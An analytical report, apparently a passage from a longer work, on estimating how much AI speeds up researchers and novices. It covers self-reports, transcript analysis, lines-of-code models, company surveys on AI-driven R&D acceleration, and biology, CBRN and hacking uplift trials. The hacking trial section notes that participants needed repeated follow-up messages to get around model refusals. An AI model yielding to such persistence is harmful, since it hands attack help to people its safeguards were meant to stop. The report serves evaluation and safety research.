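If the reported figures could be anywhere from accurate to 1.5 times too high, the threefold speed-up becomes a range of 2 to 3, and the value medians together become a range of 0.9 to 2. The conclusion about whether AI adds any value then depends on which question the analyst trusts.

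The error the trial found in people's estimates of time saved may not apply to new tools. The size of that error is uncertain, since the trial's confidence interval for the slowdown corresponds to an error factor of about 1.3 to 1.7. The trial also measured time on specific issues, and people may judge value better or worse than time. The error can't stay fixed at 40 points for large gains, because someone whose time actually falls by 80% can't overstate the saving by more than 20 points.

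Practice might have made people better judges of how much AI helps them. The survey's respondents had used coding agents for seven months on average, and inexperience with AI probably explains part of the earlier mistake. But people who no longer do a task by hand have nothing recent to compare it with. Some respondents may also have lowered their answers because they knew about the trial. METR leans towards this explanation for why its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. If respondents did lower their answers, correcting those answers by a further factor of 1.5 would count the same error twice.

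Respondents still seem to overestimate their uplift in hindsight. Their median estimate for March 2025 was 1.3, although METR's trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The trial's developers knew their code unusually well, so AI may really have sped up other people, but the estimate is close to the speedup those developers wrongly believed they had.

In a similar self-report published by OpenAI, scientists surveyed during a ChatGPT pilot estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). They were estimating new-task uplift, so even perfectly accurate answers would probably overstate the gain in value. An error as large as the 2025 one would reduce the speed-up to about 1.3.

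### Estimating unaided time from transcripts

Logs don't rely on people's memories. A researcher at METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all from January 2026. To estimate the time each person spent, the researcher counted the ten-minute windows in which that person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents the person was running.

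GPT-4o then summarised the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful parts by hand. GPT-5 was instructed to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, or for setting up agents. Dividing this estimate by the time actually spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people. The person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

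The researcher calls these factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff were. One reason is that GPT-5's errors were mostly overestimates on the 34 tasks for which staff had also estimated the unaided time, although its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs. Staff also specialise, so they would probably do their own tasks faster than a generic engineer. When several of them estimated their speed-up for particular days, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts.

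Another reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. One staff member judged that about 3.5 of eight pull requests would never have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. Suppose someone spends 10 hours on work that would take 40 by hand, and such extras account for 47% of both totals. As with the personal apps built with Claude Code, the extras were worth between the 4.7 hours spent on them and the 18.8 hours they would have taken by hand. Adding the 21.2 hours that the other work would have taken by hand gives a total value of 25.9 to 40 hours, so the uplift was between 2.6 and 4.

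The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. If someone spends four hours coding with AI at four times the speed and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

The bound is soft because some errors make the estimate too low. If a person types one message and then turns to something else for nine minutes, the whole window counts as time spent with AI, which lowers the factor. They might also have gained more from AI tools that the transcripts don't cover. At the low end of the range, the person with a factor of 1.5 would have gained nothing if GPT-5 had overestimated their unaided time by 50% on average.

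### From lines of code to research uplift

Companies can measure how much their staff produce without estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, but they then have to work out what the output is worth. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. This figure measures how much text the models wrote and gives little indication of how much more research got done.

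In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to derive researcher uplift from a similar count. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa defines researcher uplift as how many times faster researchers would have to do everything without AI to match what they achieve with it.

His simplest model assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't speed up the other half, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. If M is the growth in code and β the old share of time spent coding, then

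uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

The next step lets the elasticity vary. Code output can grow because people code faster or because they spend more time coding, so

M = coding speed-up × (share of time on coding now / share before).

Each elasticity implies a different shift in time, and therefore a different speed-up, to produce the eightfold growth.

| Elasticity | Implied coding speed-up | Share of time on coding now | Researcher uplift |
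|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift changes surprisingly little with the elasticity. If the elasticity is low, coding must have become so fast that researchers have plenty of time for everything else, whereas if it is high, they have moved most of their time to coding and a modest speed-up is enough to produce a similar uplift. Kwa thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers code 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time on coding, so he rules out elasticities below 0.5. Records of how they actually spend their time would be better evidence.

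The third step allows for the possibility that AI helps most with the least important code. Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that substitute poorly for each other (elasticity of substitution 0.5). He assumes the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took 90% of coding time before AI, an eightfold increase in lines implies speed-ups of 9.4 on low-stakes code and 2.1 on high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.33. If low-stakes code took 30%, the speed-ups are 45 and 3.6, and the uplift is 2.66.

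These are model results, not bounds, because each depends on unchecked assumptions. Kwa keeps β at 0.5 throughout, though he is very unsure of it. In the simplest model, the uplift is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7. The conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 does not hold if researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI.

### How much of the new code counts?

The eightfold figure measures lines of code, and AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers worked on issues both with and without AI, and they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 to adjust for the extra lines leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. In the simplest model, the uplift falls below 2 if AI more than doubles the lines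 needed for a given function.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times within two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But he concedes that people who produce code this quickly may stop reading it, which could let it bloat further.

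Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all the statistics for a single sanity check. He argues that such work should be worth at least 4% as much per unit of time as code people would write by hand, because most people get less than a 25-fold speed-up on it. If a barely useful line is worth 4% of a normal one, the uplift in the simplest model falls below 2 only if more than about 52% of the new code is barely useful.

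Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds failures of that size plausible. If AI uses 1.5 times as much code for the same work and about half the code has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5-fold, and the simplest model gives an uplift of 1.6. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to the elasticity, which matters least when output has grown about 7.4-fold. Anthropic's figure happened to be close to that. With 2.5-fold growth, the uplift ranges from about 1.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 2.

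Readers who replied to the note raised further objections. One thought that AI might use 50% to 100% more lines, counting unnecessary tests and instruction files. Another pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code is for products, which may win customers without advancing research. He or she added that staff may write more code because it is easy to get credit for. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, so if they code more because it has become fun or because managers notice it, the extra time isn't evidence that the code is valuable. A third reader found that his own team was limited by a shortage of good product ideas rather than of code.

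Evidence from other firms supports some of this scepticism. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully translate into greater software output, because agent-assisted code took longer to review and needed more revision. The blog post *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases.

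Kwa's model also understates uplift in one respect, because it assumes AI doesn't help with reading, planning or analysis. Speeding up that half of the job by 1.3 times would raise its estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It would be useful to follow a suggestion from one of the replies and have AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much is left.

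### What AI companies report about their own researchers

Anthropic's figures vary even more than Kwa's scenarios. When it surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, which correspond to multipliers of 1.3 and 8. The range could reflect different jobs, different ideas of what "productivity" means, or guesswork. The company's true uplift could lie outside this range, so the range isn't an identified set.

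Anthropic relied on the survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. After that, 15 people had chosen the lowest option and one had never answered directly. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted that person's response as a "no".

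This establishes little. If each of the 15 had in mind a chance of up to 50%, and the last person's could be anything up to 100%, the average could be as high as 53%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research.

A poll of 130 people put the productivity uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic described in April 2026, at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that Anthropic didn't explain what the figure meant. It could mean that the staff's current tasks would take four times as long without AI, which is new-task uplift. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, or as having the same staff do everything four times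 as fast. The last claim is much stronger, because extra people have to coordinate. Redwood guesses that the uplift in this last sense is about 1.55.

OpenAI asked a more concrete question for its November 2026 report. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that is the most they would give up, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, which is an uplift of 1.67 when measured as extra staff. The uplift would be lower if measured as faster staff. Respondents didn't have to give up any colleagues, so their answers are still guesses, but the meaning is clearer than "four times as productive".

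The same report estimates that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This success rate doesn't show how long researchers would have taken to make the same progress themselves. OpenAI also acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 60% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. If easy tasks grew from 26% to 72% of what researchers delegated, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

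Measures of how much work AI does are also hard to convert into uplift. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, weighted by working time. If people spent no time on that work and AI gave no help with the rest, the staff would be 1.35 times as fast. In practice, staff supervise Claude, which lowers the figure, and AI helps with other work, which raises it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly warns that the relationship between its own data on code and research progress is uncertain.

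### From faster researchers to faster progress

In the same document that reported the fourfold figure, Anthropic stated that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. The two statements can both be true, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs. If L is the uplift in researchers' speed and a measures how much research depends on labour rather than computing power, then

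overall pace = 2/3 × L^a + 1/3.

Redwood's best guess for a is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Researcher uplift | Overall pace if a = 0.3 | a = 0.55 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (Mythos Preview poll) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

A researcher uplift of 2.5 is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement for any of these values. An uplift of 4 is harder to reconcile, since a pace of 1.8 is hardly "well short of" 2, and the pace reaches 2 once a exceeds about 0.66. Anthropic also said that doubling its pace would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that means researchers working 40 times as fast, a would have to be about 0.25, below Redwood's whole range. Anthropic may be using a different model, or it may not have taken the poll's fourfold figure literally.

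### Inferring AI's contribution from the pace of progress

Analysts can measure how fast a company's models improve instead of estimating researcher uplift. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 doing this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

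We can't observe how fast Anthropic would have improved over the same year without AI's help. The central estimate is that the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of that acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old rate, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.4. If the central estimate is right, AI can't have doubled the pace even if it caused all of the acceleration. At the top of the original interval, AI would have doubled the pace if it caused more than about 56% of the acceleration. The result applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer problems may have been slower.

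Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

The redactions matter because Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace as a warning threshold. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and stated in its public August 2026 risk report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied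 an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

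## What do trials of dangerous-capability uplift rule out?

Productivity researchers now struggle to find people who will work without AI. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities can still run a comparison group without AI, because they recruit novices and pay them to try something new. Several dangerous-capability trials found no statistically significant uplift. This could mean AI barely helps, or that the trial was too small to tell. To decide between the two, a reader needs to know the largest uplift consistent with the results.

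### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of its kind in a real laboratory, with 153 novices. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with harmless stand-in materials and no instructions. About half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and the rest had only the internet.

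Only 4 of the 77 novices with LLMs (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence. The LLM group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with LLMs and 55% without.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimates that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model gives an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all, and about a 2.5% probability that they multiply the success rate by more than 2.62. Those probabilities assume that the typical task resembles the five in the trial.

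The LLM group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the LLM group than in the comparison group. This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so the same people are counted several times.

### What if the dropouts had stayed?

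Twenty-five people left early or missed more than four of the 39 sessions, 13 with LLMs and 12 without. The researchers credited these people with whatever they had completed and counted whatever they hadn't as failed. This rule is sensible for estimating how many people who start will succeed, since giving up is one way to fail. But a determined attacker might not give up, so it is also worth estimating what would have happened if everyone had stayed.

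Worst-case bounds on the difference in success rates at growing cells run from almost zero to 28 percentage points. The published counts imply that two dropouts in each group had already succeeded, which leaves 11 dropouts with LLMs and 10 without who might have succeeded if they had stayed. If all 10 without LLMs had succeeded and none of the 11 with LLMs had, the success rates would have been 53 of 77 with LLMs and 52 of 76 without. In the opposite case, they would have been 64 of 77 with LLMs and 42 of 76 without.

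None of the dropouts had completed the core tasks, so all 25 of those results could have changed.

| Outcome | Difference if dropouts fail (points) | 95% interval for that difference | Range if dropouts' results could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | +13.6 | −1.8 to +28.1 | +0.4 to +27.9 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to +6.9 | −17.2 to +15.5 |

The last column leaves out sampling error. When both sources of uncertainty are included, the effect on growing cells could be from about −12 to +40 points.

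The extremes are far-fetched for the core tasks. Only 9 of the 128 regular attenders completed them, so it is hard to believe that all the dropouts in one group would have. If at most two dropouts in each group would have completed them, which is still about twice the rate among regular attenders, the range shrinks to between −4.0 and +1.2 points, and sampling error becomes a larger source of uncertainty than the dropouts.

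Attendance was nearly the same in both groups, at 83% with LLMs and 84% without. Trimming bounds on the effect of LLMs are therefore narrow, about +16 to +18 percentage points for growing cells, but they apply only to people who would have stayed whichever group they were assigned to.

### Which effects does the trial exclude?

The effect was smaller than expected. The researchers sized the trial assuming that LLMs would roughly double the completion rate, and a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted a similar increase.

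| Completing the core tasks | Internet only | With LLMs | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.15 |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | | | −9.9 to +6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The trial rules out both predicted differences, since the interval ends at about 7 percentage points, but it rules out neither predicted ratio. If the true completion rates were 3% without LLMs and 7% with them, LLMs would more than double the chance of success while adding only 4 percentage points, and the trial's results would not be surprising. The researchers calculated that, at the completion rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

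The result for growing cells was also "not significant", and a gain of 28 points remains possible there. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.62, so the trial excludes a doubling for growing cells, though not for the core tasks. If a regulator is instead worried about an uplift of 10 points, the trial excludes that only for the core tasks. Anyone who wants to use a trial as evidence of safety should therefore say beforehand how much uplift would matter, and on which scale, and then check that the whole interval lies below that amount.

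The trial excludes a fivefold increase in completion for these novices and models. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated an increase of that size, if found in a future trial, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A very small trial may rule out almost nothing. In the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 4 of 5 people with ChatGPT o1 finished the task within two attempts, compared with 3 of 5 without it. A standard 95% interval for the difference is −31 to +60 percentage points. The researchers said the pilot was too small for a significance test and recommended that such studies focus on describing how AI helps or fails to help.

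### Why ratios are unstable when few controls succeed

In the Active Site trial, nine people completed the core tasks, 4 in the LLM group and 5 in the internet group. The ratio of the LLM group's completion rate to the internet group's is 0.79. If the counts had been 5 and 4, the ratio would have been 1.23, and with 6 and 3 it would have been 1.97. A reader who saw only the ratios would think that LLMs hindered people in the first case and nearly doubled their chances in the last. The difference in completion rates would have changed only from −1.4 to +3.8 percentage points.

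If no controls succeed, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is undefined. The true unaided rate may still be above zero, since 76 failures out of 76 are consistent with any rate up to about 4%. A success rate of 8% with AI could therefore be twice the unaided rate or a thousand times it.

Easy tasks cause the opposite problem. When 60% of controls finish, as in the Los Alamos pilot, AI cannot add more than 40 percentage points or multiply the success rate by more than 1.67. (Experts there helped anyone who got stuck, so the unaided rate was probably lower.) The pilot's researchers therefore recommend tasks that hardly any controls could complete, but the ratio becomes unstable on such tasks. They also suggest splitting the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which gives researchers more outcomes to compare. Researchers can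 also report the difference alongside the ratio without extra work.

### AI in the control group

Control participants who secretly use AI make uplift look smaller than it is. If a share c of them use it and benefit as much as the AI group does, then

observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference.

If half the control group cheats by using AI, a true uplift of 20 points appears as 10. The error matters most when a study reports little or no uplift, because cheating could be the reason.

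Active Site blocked LLMs on the study's computers and network. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI, two of them once and two occasionally. Another 7 gave no answer. Correcting for the four would raise the estimated effect on growing cells from 13.6 points to 14.4. If the seven had used AI too, the figure would be 15.9. Both corrections are probably too large, since occasional use is unlikely to help as much as eight weeks of access.

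The core tasks are more sensitive because few people completed them. In the most extreme case, the four controls who used AI were among the five who finished, and would have failed without it. The unaided completion rate would then be 1 in 76, and the ratio would rise from 0.79 to 3.9. That is very unlikely given how little AI they reported using, but it shows that four people could reverse the direction of the estimate. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they excluded the four. Excluding them is an imperfect remedy, because people who break the rules may be more determined or may be struggling more, in which case the remaining controls would no longer match the LLM group.

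### A much larger effect at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates training data, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds worked through most of the written questions over two months, alternating between access to LLMs and access to only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one long coding task each, under just one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

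The study's 4.16-fold gain is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with LLMs divided by the odds without them, and its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. If unaided accuracy is 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27% with LLMs. On any of these measures, the result rules out LLMs having made no difference on such problems.

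The one exception was a virus design task on which novices scored 53% with LLMs and 58% without. Everyone had received the research paper that described the method, so the control group didn't need to find it and AI had less to add.

Participants in this study could also have cheated, because the researchers logged LLM use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat. If any did, the true uplift was even larger than estimated.

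### Capability that novices left unused

LLMs working alone beat the assisted novices by wide margins on some tests. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model alone scored 49%, while assisted novices scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. A novice who had copied the best model's answers would have done far better. The comparison slightly overstates the models' advantage, because someone with several chatbots open doesn't know in advance which one is best.

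The model's own score isn't an upper bound on what people can score with its help, either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, assisted novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. A person who knew when to trust the model and when to challenge it might score higher than both.

The evidence for unused capability is more mixed in the laboratory trial. Participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of those in the LLM group never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped the models diagnose problems. But people who used LLMs more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of what participants needed to learn may have been easier to pick up by watching someone than by reading a chatbot's instructions, even with skilful prompting.

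The models also improved faster than the researchers could test them. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, one of its senior authors writes in an article for METR (2026). Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks.

### Why measured uplift is not a lower bound

Real uplift can be smaller than a trial finds, even if real users are more skilled and their models are newer. If everything else stays the same, newer models and better prompting can only add to uplift, because they improve only the outcome with AI. But users with more skill in biology also do better without AI, so AI may add less for them.

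Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 30%. It might raise the chance from 10% to 45% for a novice who prompts well, and from 70% to 80% for a trained biologist. The biologist gets the smallest uplift, even though they are the most likely of the three to succeed.

Other differences between a trial and the outside world can also make uplift smaller outside the trial. Active Site's participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which made the LLMs' advice easier to act on. The models had no safety filters. The control group could not email an expert or post a question on a forum, as a real novice could, which may have made the alternative to AI look worse than it is. To treat the trial's result as a lower bound for another setting, an analyst would have to assume that no such difference reduces uplift there. According to METR's article, nobody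 yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real effects, and this trial directly covers only one threat, that of a novice doing laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

### Developers' own trials

*Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven leading AI developers to have run a human uplift trial. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had internet access, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

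Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Ratios from such small groups are very uncertain. Suppose ten control plans average 30 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and plans written with AI average 75. The ratio is 2.5, but the 95% interval for the control average runs from about 16 to 44. Even if the AI group's average were known exactly, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.8.

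According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough uplift to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them. Under a rule like this, a small trial with an uncertain result leads to more caution than it would under a rule that requires a significant effect before anyone acts.

Anthropic's later trials tested people with more training. In the April 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for making a virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each protocol contained, any one of which would make the whole protocol fail.

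| Group | People or runs | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But those with Opus 4.6 made more errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. That could be chance, or it could be because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do their 16 hours of work and the others had three. Either way, differences of about one error between such groups are weak evidence about the models.

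The average also doesn't show whether anyone produced a working protocol, which is the outcome that matters most. Nobody did, since every protocol contained at least two critical errors. A protocol with fewer errors takes less expertise to repair, but the success rate was still zero. With only 12 people, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 22%. The model's own protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by the biologists it had assisted, so here too the typical person added little to what the model could do alone.

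Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline makes sense for tracking risk over time, because if each model were compared with the previous year's free chatbots, every release might show a small uplift while the total kept growing.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, Anthropic relied on expert ratings, automated tests and an exercise in which five biologists worked with specialists in using LLMs. Seven of the nine participants asked thought the exercise would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without the model. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. It already assumes that models at this level can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and protects the models accordingly, so a trial of novices might not change its decision. Whether these models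 can replace rare experts is still an open question. In an outside review, MCNAIR urged the company to run larger human studies and commission independent assessments.

### A trial with 527 participants

Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues describe, recruited 527 people with little relevant training, so size was not its main limitation. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts rated the plans without knowing which involved AI. The study found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model, and in a retest it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

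Material uplift requires an improvement on at least one measure that is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equals at least 10% of the scale. The improvement must meet both conditions for plans written with AI from the start and for plans first written without AI and then revised with it. This strict definition protects against false alarms but makes it easy to miss a real effect. If the true improvement on some measure were exactly 10% of the scale, the estimate would fall below the cut-off about half the time, even before the other conditions applied. The absence of material uplift in the other three areas therefore doesn't show that the true effect is below 10%, which would require the upper end of the interval to be below 10%.

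The comparison for revised plans also can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second look. Participants wrote a plan on one day without AI and improved it on another day with AI, but nobody revised a plan without AI. This could inflate the estimated benefit of AI, while the strict definition lowers it.

Like most such studies, this one measured the quality of plans. The experts estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, but nobody could check their estimates.

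### Trials of hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks, about half of them with AI. AI's effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not significant.

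On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Both figures are imprecise, but they illustrate why uplift for novices can't serve as a lower bound on uplift for more skilled users. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them the basic skills or the motivation to keep going.

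Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. As with METR's unfinished tasks, comparing only finishers could understate the speed-up, because AI may have helped slower participants finish.

Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. This result is almost useless for estimating a ratio, but it limits how high the absolute success rate could be. If all 78 people with AI failed, a true success rate above about 4% would be hard to reconcile with the data. That limit applies only to people like the participants, using the models as they were set up in the trial. Half of the AI group had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get around the refusals, so a model without safeguards might have helped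 more. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, and the limit doesn't apply to their successors.

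## What can data without a full experiment support?

Most companies give staff access to AI, let them decide whether to use it, and then compare the people who do with the people who don't. The worst-case range for AI's effect from this comparison always includes zero, so ruling out zero requires assuming some limit on how much the two groups differ. Data on bail, loan and hiring decisions also lack outcomes for people who are not released, approved or hired.

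### When stronger workers adopt AI first

Suppose 45% of AI users finish a project on time and 25% of non-users do, so users are 1.8 times as likely to finish on time. AI may not cause this difference. Suppose strong workers finish on time in 45% of cases and everyone else in 15%, with or without AI. If all AI users and a third of non-users are strong workers, the rates will be 45% and 25%. Strength is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded trait that affects both who uses AI and how well they do.

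Comparing people with the same job and experience removes only the confounding that those records capture. The E-value, introduced by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding in 2017, measures how strong the remaining confounding would have to be to explain the whole difference. For a ratio of success rates RR,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A trait that is a times as common among users and makes success b times as likely can produce a ratio of at most a × b / (a + b − 1). If a and b are equal, both must be at least 1.8 + √1.44 = 3 to explain a ratio of 1.8. In the example, strong workers are three times as common among users and three times as likely to finish on time, so strength is only just enough to explain the result. A trait that is only twice as common among users would have to make success nine times as likely.

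Allowing for sampling error lowers the E-value. With 400 users and 400 non-users, the 95% interval for the ratio starts at about 1.47, which has an E-value of 2.3. The E-value also depends on whether the analyst counts on-time or late finishes. Non-users finish late 1.36 times as often as users (75% against 55%), so the same data give an E-value of only 2.1 when the analyst counts late finishes.

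The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's measure, Γ (gamma), limits how much a hidden trait can affect people's choice to use AI. If two people look alike in the records and their chances of using AI are p₁ and p₂, then

1/Γ ≤ [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] ≤ Γ.

At Γ = 1, the choice to use AI is as good as random among similar people. At Γ = 2, one of two similar people may have twice the other's odds of using AI.

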